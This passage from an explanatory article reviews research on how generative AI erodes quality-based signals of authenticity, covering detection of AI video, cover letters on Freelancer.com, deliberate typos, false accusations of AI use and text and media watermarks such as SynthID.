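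Even the remaining gain may not come from looking at quality. People may spot a fake by its strange mouth and only then say that the video quality was poor. Doss and colleagues did not vary the quality of the clips, and they describe this part of their analysis as correlational. They found a larger effect for familiarity with the speaker's views. In all five groups, people who relied on it were 38 to 48 points more likely to recognise an authentic clip.

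Neither of these experiments included video that a generator made from scratch. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips in random order, half real and half AI-made. Designers made the AI clips in three ways and kept the best of several attempts. For text-to-video clips, Google's Veo 3 generated everything from the designers' written descriptions. For image-to-video clips, a program animated a still picture. For outpainting clips, a program added invented surroundings to a real video.

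Participants recognised 79% of the image-to-video clips as AI, but only 49% of the outpainted ones and 43% of the text-to-video ones. They also called 36% of the real clips AI, so d′ for the text-to-video clips was about 0.2, as it was for Pavão's photographs. Overall, participants called only about 47% of the clips AI when half of them were, so the averages don't support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that participants were generally biased towards assuming clips were AI-made.

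Participants showed a bias about one subject, natural scenery, calling real footage of it AI slightly more than half the time. Sarfraz and colleagues suggest that AI landscapes tend to be pristine, which may have made attractive real ones look suspect. Outpainting was hardest to spot in historical scenes, where participants recognised 32% of the clips, compared with 61% in natural scenery. Old film is often scratched and soft, so it may hide a generator's mistakes as security footage does. But the study had only two outpainted clips per subject, and the researchers gave all 36 clips the same resolution and similar visual quality to remove such differences.

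Liu and colleagues used videos closer to what people see online. They collected 10,000 clips, about 70% of them made or altered by AI, and compressed every clip as reposting would. The real videos included footage of crime, disasters, wars and surveillance. They then had 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judge 22 of the clips, 12 of them AI-made. Participants were right 54.7% of the time, while calling every clip AI would have been right 54.5% of the time.

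The viewers could tell the AI clips from the real ones a little, so that comparison understates their ability. They recognised 44.5% of the AI clips and called 33% of the real ones AI, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. The specialists did no better than the undergraduates, with 52.1% right against 55.0%. The specialists recognised only a third of the AI clips but also called only a quarter of the real ones AI, so they were mainly more reluctant to say "AI".

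Liu and colleagues also deliberately removed clues. They cropped some clips because AI errors often appear near the edges, made real and AI clips equally long, and randomly changed the speed of 40% of them. The result therefore applies to clips prepared to give viewers few clues. It doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from compression, since the viewers never saw uncompressed versions. The undergraduates' best score, 65%, was on the four clips representing compression, but four clips are too few to establish much.

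| Study | What people judged | Did picture quality vary? | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler and colleagues | Still frames of real and altered faces | Yes, at three levels | 72%, 71% and 61% |
| Doss and colleagues | Clips of people speaking | No | 50–66% of real clips, 46–80% of deepfakes |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent clips of varied scenes | No, all 1080p | 60% |
| Liu and colleagues | Varied clips after simulated reposting | Not in a controlled way for viewers, only for software | 54.7% |

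The direct evidence that poor footage makes fakes harder for people to spot comes from still images of 2019 fakes. It is credible because the mechanism is simple and viewers' accuracy fell sharply, but the exact effect on today's AI videos is unknown.

### Software that looks for traces

A program might notice signs of AI video that a person can't. Rössler and colleagues found that their best program correctly classified about 99% of uncompressed frames, 98% of lightly compressed ones and 85% of heavily compressed ones. An older method based on hand-designed statistics fell from 98% on uncompressed frames to 56% on heavily compressed ones, below the human score. The better programs handled compression better than people did, as long as their developers had trained them on similar material.

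Liu and colleagues tested 18 detectors on their 10,000 clips without any such training. They set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag only 1% of the real clips, because a false accusation can harm a real person. At that setting, the best detector, WaveRep, caught 14% of the fakes. In a feed where 50 of every 1,000 clips are AI-made, it would catch seven fakes and wrongly flag nine or ten real clips, so most of the clips it flagged would be real.

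Researchers tested four detectors on the same clips before compression and after up to 30 rounds of it. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. WaveRep, which looks for faint traces in the fine detail, scored 0.93 on uncompressed clips and fell almost to 0.5 within five rounds. D3, which looks at how a clip changes from one frame to the next, was stable but never good, scoring about 0.69 throughout.

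Another detector, Skyra-RL, scored 0.74 on an older set of test videos but only 0.63 on the new clips before any compression. Poor footage is therefore only part of the problem, since a detector can also fail on generators and subjects that are new to it.

Some detection programs also mistake bad filming for fakery, just as viewers do when they take compression blocks for AI errors. Liu and colleagues included real videos with camera faults common in phone footage, such as a lens hunting for focus or grain from filming in the dark. The false alarm rate of one program, D3, was 39 percentage points higher on these than on ordinary real videos.

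Detectors that reason about what a scene shows had the opposite weakness. Ivy-xDetector, for example, caught about a third as many fakes among clips showing things like security footage, war or accidents as among clips of other subjects. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the clips' low quality, chaotic movement and plausible stories, which match real footage of such events. The same expectation of how real footage looks helped the rabbit clip, and here it makes programs less reliable on the fakes that could do the most harm.

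Other researchers are more optimistic about compression. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes a detector that scored about 0.97 on uncompressed clips and still found useful evidence after common video compression. Shrinking the frames and restoring them to full size barely affected it. These tests were milder than repeated reposting, though, and WaveRep coped better with one round of compression than with several.

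### What suspicion does to real footage

Kolina Koltai, an investigator at Bellingcat, which verifies events from public evidence, told Michigan Public that she worries less that people will believe fakes than that "people won't believe real videos". Bystanders' videos are important evidence of wrongdoing by individuals and the police. They are often shaky, grainy or shot from too far away, so people who learn to distrust bad footage will distrust much of this evidence.

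Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, recruited 1,093 people in the UK for an experiment with clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group watched five real clips. Another watched four of those clips and a well-made deepfake, without a warning. When asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group said yes, compared with 32.9% of the second. Both groups most often picked out the same real clip as unusual.

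A third group saw the same clips as the second but knew beforehand that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked the fake and nothing else. The rest wrongly picked at least one real clip, either because they picked more than one clip (45%) or because the single clip they picked was real (about a third). Still, 39% of those who picked just one clip chose correctly, about twice the 20% expected from random choice.

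Comparing the three groups doesn't show exactly how much doubt the warning caused, because the researchers asked the warned group a different question. For evidence of this effect, Lewis and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ternovski and colleagues warned people in general terms that AI can now make realistic fake videos. The warning made people more likely to disbelieve the videos shown with it, whether real or fake.

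Lewis and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Viewers combine what they see with their prior belief about how many videos are fake. If they can't tell real from fake by looking, they must rely on that prior belief, which a general warning raises for every clip. In detection theory, the warning changes their criterion without increasing their sensitivity. The Tom Cruise experiment fits this account. Among participants who received no warning, those who already knew about deepfakes were about 12 points more likely to report something odd, but the presence of an actual deepfake made no significant difference to this.

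People who do something wrong on camera can exploit such doubt by claiming that the real footage is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". Doubt can also contribute to political unrest. In Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether the tactic works. Participants learned of a real scandal involving one of four politicians, mostly through text, though two experiments also used video. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician dismissed the story as fake. One version appealed to the difficulty of knowing what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents to rally supporters.

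When participants had only read about the scandal, both versions of the false claim raised support for the politician. They worked better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a plain denial. They mostly failed against video, although blaming opponents helped to discredit the footage in one of the two video experiments. The claims did not generally make participants trust the media less or consistently make them disbelieve the scandal. Some of the added support may have come from supporters who welcomed an excuse.

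This is better news for real footage than Koltai's worry suggests, but it may not last. The results appeared in February 2024, before tools like Sora let anyone make convincing video from a typed description. If viewers rejected the politicians' claims about video because they thought it was hard to fake, its advantage over text should shrink as they learn how easy faking it has become. In October 2025, Hansen predicted in The Star that nobody would accept video as proof of anything. The experiments also didn't test whether the quality of the footage mattered, since they only compared video with text. A politician would probably find it easier to deny a dark, blurred recording than a clear one.

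Michigan Public recommends checks that depend less on what a clip looks like. One real video in its quiz showed an immigration raid in Chicago. It came from an online forum for the neighbourhood where the raid happened, and news organisations had reported the raid at the time. Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking online claims, advises looking at what else an account has posted. He says people can easily fake a video, but not ten years of posts about Chicago hot dogs. An old account is a better signal than a grainy picture because it is much harder for a stranger to produce. It can still mislead, since a local can share a fake and a forger can buy an old account. The check also can't help verify an important video from a bystander who has never posted before.

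## Job applications and everyday writing, where polish lost its meaning and typos gained one

Employers have also started to rely more on a person's record than on their cover letter. A good letter used to take hours to write. As a column in Knowledge at Wharton explains, applicants made that effort only for jobs that suited them, so a strong letter helped employers identify the candidates who deserved a careful look. Chatbots now write such letters in seconds. In an interview with Fortune (2026), the economist Judd Kessler predicted that cover letters will soon disappear, either because everybody will have AI write a good one and employers will ignore them all, or because employers will stop asking for them.

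Kessler describes a pooling outcome, like the one in which anyone could write a good letter in twelve minutes. Two groups of economists have looked for it in the records of Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers around the world apply.

### What a tailored letter told employers

Applicants on Freelancer.com name a price and write a short proposal, which serves as a cover letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. Their data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications, and include the time of every click.

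To measure how well applicants had tailored their proposals, they had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, compare each proposal with the job post and give it 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five criteria concerned the particular job, with points for evidence that the worker had read the details, avoided stock phrases, understood the goal, understood how complex the task was and shown some initiative. The other four covered general quality, namely the right skills, relevant experience, clear and mostly correct English, and a professional tone.

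The job-specific criteria counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A proposal more than 96% identical to another by the same worker got zero job-specific points. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the average score was 5.2. A score one standard deviation higher, or about three points, improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, when the average asking price was about $150. Employers seem to have valued only the job-specific part, since the general part, which included grammar and tone, had no detectable effect on whom they hired. A freelancer could write one flawless proposal and paste it into a hundred applications, so even before ChatGPT, good English alone showed little about the effort behind any one of them.

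The researchers also measured effort as the time between opening the job post and submitting the proposal, which averaged only a minute and a half. The same worker's proposals scored higher when they took longer, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals that scored three points higher were about five percentage points more likely to lead to a five-star rating. Controlling for time spent weakened this link by 41%. So the score was useful largely because it reflected time spent, which employers couldn't see.

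This fits Spence's theory if more able workers find the effort easier, but the records don't show that directly. People may just spend longer applying for jobs that suit them, as the Wharton column suggests. In that case, a tailored proposal was more a sign of a good match than of general ability.

In April 2023 Freelancer.com added a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. In the last four months of the data, from late March 2024, proposals written with the button scored 11.9 on average, and the average for all proposals had risen to 7.5. In the raw data, workers with higher-scoring proposals were no longer hired more often. After adjusting for price, reputation and country, a score one standard deviation higher was still worth about $15 to employers. But the score no longer predicted a five-star job, and among workers who used the button, those who spent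 longer on their proposals had lower scores.

The time workers took still predicted good work almost as strongly as before. Careful workers still did better jobs, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals.

Proposal scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, with a standard deviation of 4.6 instead of 3.0, because some workers used the new tools while others kept pasting the same text. Employers could still see which proposals were tailored, but tailoring now mostly showed that a worker had used one of these tools, which took little effort.

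### A simulated market without the signal

These records can't show how much good workers lost, because nobody observes ability directly and many other things changed after 2022. To estimate the loss, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market as it was before ChatGPT.

In the model, workers know their own ability and what it would cost them to do the job, but employers don't. Each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into a proposal. More effort tends to produce a better-tailored proposal, though luck also plays a part, and the effort is easier for abler workers. Employers see the price, the proposal, and facts such as the worker's country and reputation on the site, then choose whoever seems the best value, or nobody.

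Galdin and Silbert assumed that each worker had chosen the best price and effort for someone in their position, then estimated from the real data the ability and costs that would explain those choices. By these estimates, the correlation between a worker's ability and their proposal's score was 0.55. Reputation, country and speed of applying explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher.

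They then simulated the same market without proposals, leaving employers only prices and the visible facts to go on. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers lost a way to show their ability, and because they tended to have higher costs, they could not easily win on price either. Hiring of people who were both very able and very expensive fell by 24%, the largest drop of any group.

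In the simulation, employers hired less able workers but paid about 5% less, so they were hardly worse off. Workers as a group lost about 4% of their gains from the market, even though they no longer spent time on writing.

These percentages come from the model, and nobody has counted such a shift among real workers. The model also assumes that proposals worked as Spence's signals do, so it can't confirm that they did. It removes the signal completely, but real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024 and could look for other evidence. The winning applicant's average price fell from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 after it, which is close to the simulated drop but only weak support for the model, because the average asking price fell by about the same proportion and many other things changed in those years.

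### What employers did next

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the button's arrival, using 5.8 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs on the same site between January and September 2023. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, based on how many words a letter and a job post share, with more weight on rare words. The researchers could see who had used the button, but employers could not.

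Only workers on the more expensive membership plans had the button, so Cui and colleagues could compare them with other workers before and after its launch. Using the button made letters about 1.3 standard deviations more tailored. Workers who had tailored their letters least gained the most, which narrowed the gap between good and bad letter-writers. About 17% of all letters after the launch came from the button, and workers sent more than three-quarters of these within a minute of pressing it.

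Before the launch, employers were more likely to call back applicants who sent tailored letters (a callback on this site means starting a private chat). Afterwards, the link between tailoring and callbacks was 52% weaker, and the link between tailoring and job offers had disappeared. The change appeared in the first month. The fall was 51% among employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch and 29% among the rest, perhaps because the first group remembered what the letters used to look like.

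The drop was largest for letters written with the button (70%), which suggests that employers could recognise some of them. But tailoring also lost 36% of its value in letters written without it. Some of those may have come from ChatGPT, since OpenAI had released the much better GPT-4 a month before the launch. The rest came from people who had done the work themselves and got less credit for it than they would have a few months earlier. In Spence's terms, this is pooling, which hurts honest applicants because employers who can't tell the two kinds of letter apart have to trust both less.

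Employers turned to evidence that was harder to produce. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the site, grew 22% stronger. A good record is hard to fake because it takes many finished jobs to build, but newcomers don't have one and had relied on cover letters to make up for that.

Cui and colleagues found no visible change in how many jobs employers filled, how many were completed or what workers earned. This can be reconciled with the simulation, because the letters had lost only part of their value over these five months and the model predicts only 1.5% fewer filled jobs anyway. The larger predicted effect, on which workers get hired, doesn't show up in totals. The studies differ on how well reputation can replace letters. Cui and colleagues think it partly did. If Galdin and Silbert are right that visible facts explain only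 3% of the differences in ability, employers who switched to reputation were using a reliable record from which they could learn little about ability.

Both studies cover the same button on Freelancer.com, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different markets. The site also shows employers more of a worker's history than most recruiters see, so a recruiter hiring school-leavers would have less to judge applicants by.

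The time workers spend editing may still matter. Among letters written with the button, about three more minutes of editing went with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of winning the job, compared with an average chance of only 0.44%. Workers whose letters were well tailored before the launch also edited for longer. The extra editing may have improved the letters, or workers may have spent more time on the jobs they had the best chance of getting.

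### Personal statements

Many universities and hospitals ask applicants for a personal statement. In studies that Ramos reviewed, eight surgeons who read statements for a spine surgery fellowship could not tell which ones AI had written, and seventeen readers for a medical school guessed correctly 56% of the time. Readers in both studies often judged the AI-written statements to be better.

That preference matters more than the 56%. If readers can't recognise AI statements but like them more, applicants who write their own will lose places to applicants who used AI, and the readers won't know why. Choosing the best-written statements would then tend to favour AI users.

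The exception is the two raters who scored 97% and 99% on applications to a physical therapy programme and agreed with each other almost perfectly. They may have been like the daily ChatGPT users who recognised nearly every AI article, or the AI statements may have shared some obvious pattern. Either way, an applicant could make the task harder by editing the text.

Ramos doesn't think selectors should try to get better at this, and would have them judge a statement only on what they can check, such as what the applicant has done and decided. Good prose was always a doubtful guide to a good surgeon, and applicants with money could hire an editor long before chatbots. AI gives the same help to people who can't afford an editor, including those whose first language isn't English. The argument is strong for grammar and style, which Freelancer.com's employers also seem to have ignored, but weaker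 for evidence of effort. The tailored proposals had been informative because they took time to write, and a selector who reads only for facts gives up that information too.

### From carelessness to care

Typos used to count against the writer. Ellison, Heino and Gibbs (2006) interviewed 34 users of a large American dating site in 2003. They paid close attention to small details in profiles and took misspellings as evidence of little education or little interest. One woman wondered what other parts of a man's life suffered from the same inattention. The users trusted spelling because they saw it as a cue, something people give off without meaning to.

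Even then it was partly under the writer's control. One user wrote his emails in a word processor to check their spelling. That made correct spelling easy, but it still showed that the writer had bothered to run the check. Readers continued to judge people by their errors. Dolan (2019), in *Typos in your online dating profile can make you seem less attractive*, reports research from Tilburg University in which language errors made profile owners seem less attractive, and different kinds of error suggested different character faults.

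In Hindi (2026), *Does a typo prove you're human?*, Ellison says "we've kind of come full circle", because a typo may now suggest that someone cared enough to write the message personally. According to The Atlantic's *The Typo Vibe Shift*, some job applicants put typos in their cover letters on purpose to show that no AI wrote the letters, and people praise celebrities and chief executives as authentic when their messages are full of mistakes.

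Professional writers do similar things. Sarah Suzuki Harvard, a copywriter in Brooklyn, says in To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn't Use AI*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, that she now uses "aggressively casual language" and many exclamation marks. She dislikes writing this way but fears people will accuse her of using a chatbot.

Nobody seems to have measured how common this is, or whether employers respond to it. The evidence that typos used to count against writers includes an experiment, but the evidence that they now help consists of anecdotes and one expert's guess.

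### When leaving out the polish makes sense

In 2002 the economists Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To published a model of what they called countersignalling. In it, middling people set themselves apart from weak ones by sending a signal that takes money or effort to send, and the best people set themselves apart from the middling by not sending it. The best can do this because receivers have some other, imperfect information about them. For example, newly rich people may display their wealth, while those from old families don't need to.

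Suppose equal numbers of weak, middling and excellent applicants apply for a job. If the employer could tell them apart, it would make them offers they value at 0, 6 and 10 hours of effort respectively. Besides the letter, the employer sees a reference, which is always good for excellent applicants, good half the time for middling ones and never good for weak ones. Polishing a letter takes a middling applicant half an hour and a weak one eight hours.

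The employer assumes that a polished letter comes from a middling applicant, a rough letter with a good reference from an excellent one, and a rough letter with a bad reference from a weak one. A polished letter brings an offer of 6, and each hour spent polishing subtracts 1. A middling applicant needs half an hour to polish and ends up with 5.5, compared with an average of 5 from sending a rough letter and relying on the reference. A weak applicant would need eight hours, which outweighs the offer. An excellent applicant does best with a rough letter, which brings an offer of 10. Applicants therefore act as the employer expects, and a rough letter identifies the best of them as long as a good reference comes with it.

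Now a chatbot lets a weak applicant polish a letter in twelve minutes. All the weak applicants do so, and polished letters come equally from weak and middling applicants, so the people who send them are worth 3 on average. Middling applicants then do better with a rough letter and a 50% chance of a good reference. Once they switch, only weak applicants send polished letters. Polish now marks an applicant as weak, so the weak applicants want to avoid it too. In the end everybody sends rough letters, and the employer has to decide by the references. Similarly, employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to work histories.

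This explains why typos suit chief executives. Everyone who gets the email already knows that its author runs the company, so nobody concludes that the author can't spell. If an employer has never heard of an applicant, and the applicant has no reference or a bad one, a rough letter makes them look like a weak candidate, just as it did in 2003. Applicants who copy the chief executive's typos lack the reputation that makes those typos work.

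However, most people who add typos today are trying to show that a person wrote the text, rather than to show confidence. A typo can't show that, because someone using AI can add one just as easily. Some of the people in To Vima's article draft with AI and then roughen the text. One leaves in the occasional accidental typo, and another replaces each long dash with two short ones to make the text look handmade. Andy O'Bryan, who runs an online group for entrepreneurs interested in AI, often notices a single mistake in the middle of an otherwise perfect paragraph. Companies also sell software that roughens text, and the prompts that made chatbots pass for human already included instructions to misspell words.

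Suppose that 40 of every 100 human-written letters have a typo, and only 2 of every 100 AI-written ones do. If the two kinds are equally common, a letter with a typo is human-written 95% of the time (40 of 42). Once enough AI users add typos that 30 of every 100 AI-written letters have one, the figure falls to 57% (40 of 70). If people who write their own letters also proofread more carefully, because many employers still dislike mistakes, a typo may soon be no evidence of who wrote a letter. It could still hurt the applicant, since employers penalize carelessness whoever wrote the letter.

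### Most readers aren't suspicious

All this assumes that readers wonder whether AI was used. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found that most don't. They asked 647 Americans to imagine that someone called Alex had emailed them. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter for a job as a data analyst, or comments from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all four. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence.

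One group learned nothing about how Alex had written the email. A second read that Alex had written every word, a third that a chatbot had written the whole email and Alex had not changed it, and a fourth that either could be true. The table gives the average impression in standard deviations, with zero as the average for all participants.

| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
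| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who knew that a chatbot had written the email thought much worse of Alex, and some called Alex lazy or insincere. People who didn't know how it was written thought as well of Alex as those who had read that Alex wrote it alone. They did not seem to consider at all that AI might have written it, although 46% of the participants had used a chatbot in the previous two weeks to write or edit a message to someone.

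The group that knew the message could be either rated Alex between the other two groups. If their rating was a weighted average of the other two, they put the chance that a chatbot had written the message at about 19% for the email and 14% for the cover letter. Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, but the 46% counts people who had used a chatbot for a message even once, or only to edit it. The average participant had done so on about two days out of 14, so 19% may be a fair estimate for an ordinary email, though 14% is probably too low for a cover letter. The group that knew nothing is better evidence of naivety, because its members rated Alex as if the chance were zero.

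*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment seven months later, which had the same results with 654 new participants and other kinds of message, including a dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. Molnar also reports in The Conversation that people who often used AI themselves marked the sender down slightly less than others did when they learned that AI had written the message, but were no more suspicious when they learned nothing about its author. This sets them apart from the readers who were so good at spotting AI articles, but those readers knew they were looking for AI.

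The employers on Freelancer.com reacted within a month, so suspicion must depend on circumstances. They had money at stake, and a typical job drew dozens of applications, so they could see many suddenly well-tailored letters side by side. By contrast, Zhu and Molnar's participants each read one email from an imaginary person. Molnar's next studies will test whether high stakes or a bad experience makes people watchful.

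This is a reason not to add typos on purpose. Most readers of an ordinary message will assume that a person wrote it, so a typo won't help with them and may make the writer look careless. It could help only with a suspicious reader who hasn't yet realised that other people add typos on purpose too.

### People who did write it themselves

Teachers may be the most suspicious readers. Molnar told Dolan that universities' vigilance about AI easily turns into "full-on paranoia", and that some instructors see AI in writing that may be entirely human. Students have filed a growing number of lawsuits after colleges failed or expelled them on suspicion of using AI.

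One study that Ramos reviewed gave 63 university lecturers excerpts modelled on German theses. They recognised 57% of the AI-written excerpts and mistook 36% of the human-written ones for AI. If a lecturer with those rates read 100 theses, 20 of them written by AI, they would suspect about 11 of the AI-written theses and 29 of the others. More than seven in ten of their suspicions would fall on the wrong student.

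A real lecturer would also talk to the student and look at earlier work before accusing them, which should prevent some mistakes. But earlier work can mislead too. One of the AI users in To Vima's article suspects former classmates of using AI because they "couldn't write a paper" and now post well-organised arguments, though they may have learned to write since.

Writers falsely accused of using AI have trouble defending themselves because nothing in a finished text proves that a person wrote it. Harvard compares the mood to McCarthyism and says people demand "proof of something that can't be proven". Ryan Johnson, a financial adviser, stopped using AI for his blog and now fills it with obscure quotations from the sitcom *The Office*, but readers still ask whether he uses AI. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the novel *Shy Girl* over allegations that AI had written part of it,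 though its author said she had not used AI herself.

Good writers are likely to face more of this, because chatbots learned from good writing and their developers train them to be clear. Ivan Jackson, whose company sells software that makes AI text sound human, says AI detectors increasingly flag text that people have rewritten, and he suspects that people are now picking up AI's style without noticing. Jackson has a product to sell, but the effect is plausible.

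People writing in a second language probably fare worst. If their English has mistakes, some readers will think they are uneducated, and others may suspect AI, since readers of online profiles tended to take grammatical problems as a sign of it. If they correct the mistakes with a spelling checker or a friend's help, the text may look too good for someone who speaks with an accent. Deliberate typos don't help them either, because an employer may blame a native speaker's typo on haste but is likely to take the same typo from a non-native speaker as poor English.

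AI detectors can make this worse. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven of them on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors flag predictable wording, and learners of a language tend to use common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share labelled as AI-written fell to about 12%.

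## Watermarks and provenance records as signals that do not depend on quality

The detectors that mislabelled the TOEFL essays rely on wording typical of chatbots, so they classify a text by its style, as readers do. A company that runs a generator can instead add a watermark to everything the generator produces. The watermark may be visible or detectable only by software, and it shows that the content came from that system. A provenance record is signed information attached to a file about where the file came from and how people edited it. A flawless picture can carry either one as easily as a clumsy picture can, so neither stops working as generators improve.

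Software can watermark an image by slightly altering many of its millions of pixels without anyone noticing. Text has only words, so a text watermark has to lie in the choice of words.

### Counting favoured words

Much of the later work on text watermarks builds on a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. To add the watermark, a program feeds the previous token and a secret key into a formula that divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The division looks random and changes with the previous token, so "grey" might be green after "and" but red after "a". The program then raises the scores of the green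 tokens, and the model picks the next token as usual.

The boost that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in their main example multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If green and red tokens would otherwise be equally likely, the model picks a green one 88% of the time. If one red token would otherwise be 99% likely, as "Obama" nearly is after "Barack", the model still picks it about 93% of the time. The watermark therefore mostly affects word choice where several words would fit.

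People who write without the key hit green tokens about half the time, by luck. Anyone who has the key can rebuild the lists, count the green tokens and work out how surprising the count is. If G of T tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. In a passage of 200 tokens, chance gives about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A passage with 130 has a z of about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest accusing a text only if z is above 4, which happens by luck in about three of every 100,000 human-written texts.

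A passage of 24 tokens with 16 green ones has a slightly higher share of green, but its z-score is only about 1.6. About one in 13 human-written passages of that length would have at least as many green tokens.

| Passage | Green tokens | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 130 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 24 tokens | 16 | 12 | 1.6 |
| 200 tokens, half of them a person's own paragraphs | 115 | 100 | 2.1 |
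| 800 tokens, half of them a person's own paragraphs | 460 | 400 | 4.2 |

If 65% of a watermarked text's tokens are green, the text needs about 180 tokens to pass the detection threshold. If a person writes half of it, the text has to be four times as long, because at any given length the excess of green tokens halves while the random variation in their number stays the same.

When the researchers had a small language model write about 500 passages of 200 tokens, the test caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed had predictable wording, such as text the model had memorised and copied almost word for word. A test with a false alarm rate of three in 100,000 would mistake human writing for AI far less often than the university lecturers in Ramos's review, who did so with 36% of human-written thesis excerpts.

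That rate holds only if the tokens are independent, and they aren't when the writer repeats a phrase. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a biography could contain dozens of green tokens from the name alone. The researchers fix this by counting each distinct pair of tokens only once.

### SynthID in late 2026

The most widely used watermark is Google's SynthID, a family of methods for text, images, audio and video. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the text version. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its own unaltered probabilities, then chooses among them in a knockout tournament where the key and the preceding few tokens determine the winner of each match. In the version meant to preserve quality, each token is as likely to appear as it would be without the watermark, averaged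 over all possible keys. Google compared ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini answers with and without the watermark and found no significant difference.

In August 2026 Anthropic began to mark Claude's text with a version of this method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves still look random to the players, but someone who knows pi can check them against its digits afterwards. According to the same explanation, the mark is weak wherever Claude has little choice of words. In most texts, only one answer is right after "2 + 2 =", and when Claude only proofreads a person's essay, only its corrections can carry the mark.

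Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European Union's code on marking AI content, replied to critics that nudging a model's word choice to watermark its writing lowers quality only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). After discussions with the main providers, the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many of the texts people most want to check are shorter, including the online profiles that Jakesch and colleagues tested.

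Images and sound have much more room for a watermark. By October 2026 Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. That month Google opened its detector, previously limited to selected journalists and researchers, to anyone with an account. The detector recognises media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and support for Apple is to follow.

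SynthID Detector returns either "detected" or "not detected". Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, lists the reasons Google gives for a miss. The file may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID or from a time before it did, or heavy editing and compression may have weakened the mark. Google also says the detector can, very rarely, find a mark in a file that never had one. Google publishes no error rates for the public site. In its own tests of a variant for partner companies, the detector caught 99.72% of marked images after the worst alterations tested, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked ones.

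A positive result means less than many users will assume. Google's sample result reads that the media "was made or edited with Google AI", so a real photograph from which someone has erased a lamp post using Google's tools could get the same result as an invented scene.

### Who can read the mark

Google's public detector doesn't check text, so a reader can't paste in a suspicious email, although Constantin reports that OpenAI began watermarking ChatGPT's text the same week the detector opened. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that its text detector is open only to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some companies with legal duties. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains why the companies keep the keys secret. In a scheme like the green lists, the same key makes and checks the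 mark, so anyone who had it could put Claude's mark on text that Claude didn't write.

Outsiders can't easily find the mark by experiment either. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The test repeatedly has a model write a string of digits and then choose one of four words. Preceding tokens influence a watermarked model's choice, so some strings should push it towards particular words whatever the rest of the sentence contains. Ten versions of the test found no sign of a watermark.

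The test can miss a working watermark. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the tokens before it have already occurred, and a provider may choose to count the user's request as part of that history. Digits that a model copies from the request would then be unmarked, and those are the digits the test checks. When Desyatirikov built this feature into a small open model, the published test no longer detected the watermark, although it was still there.

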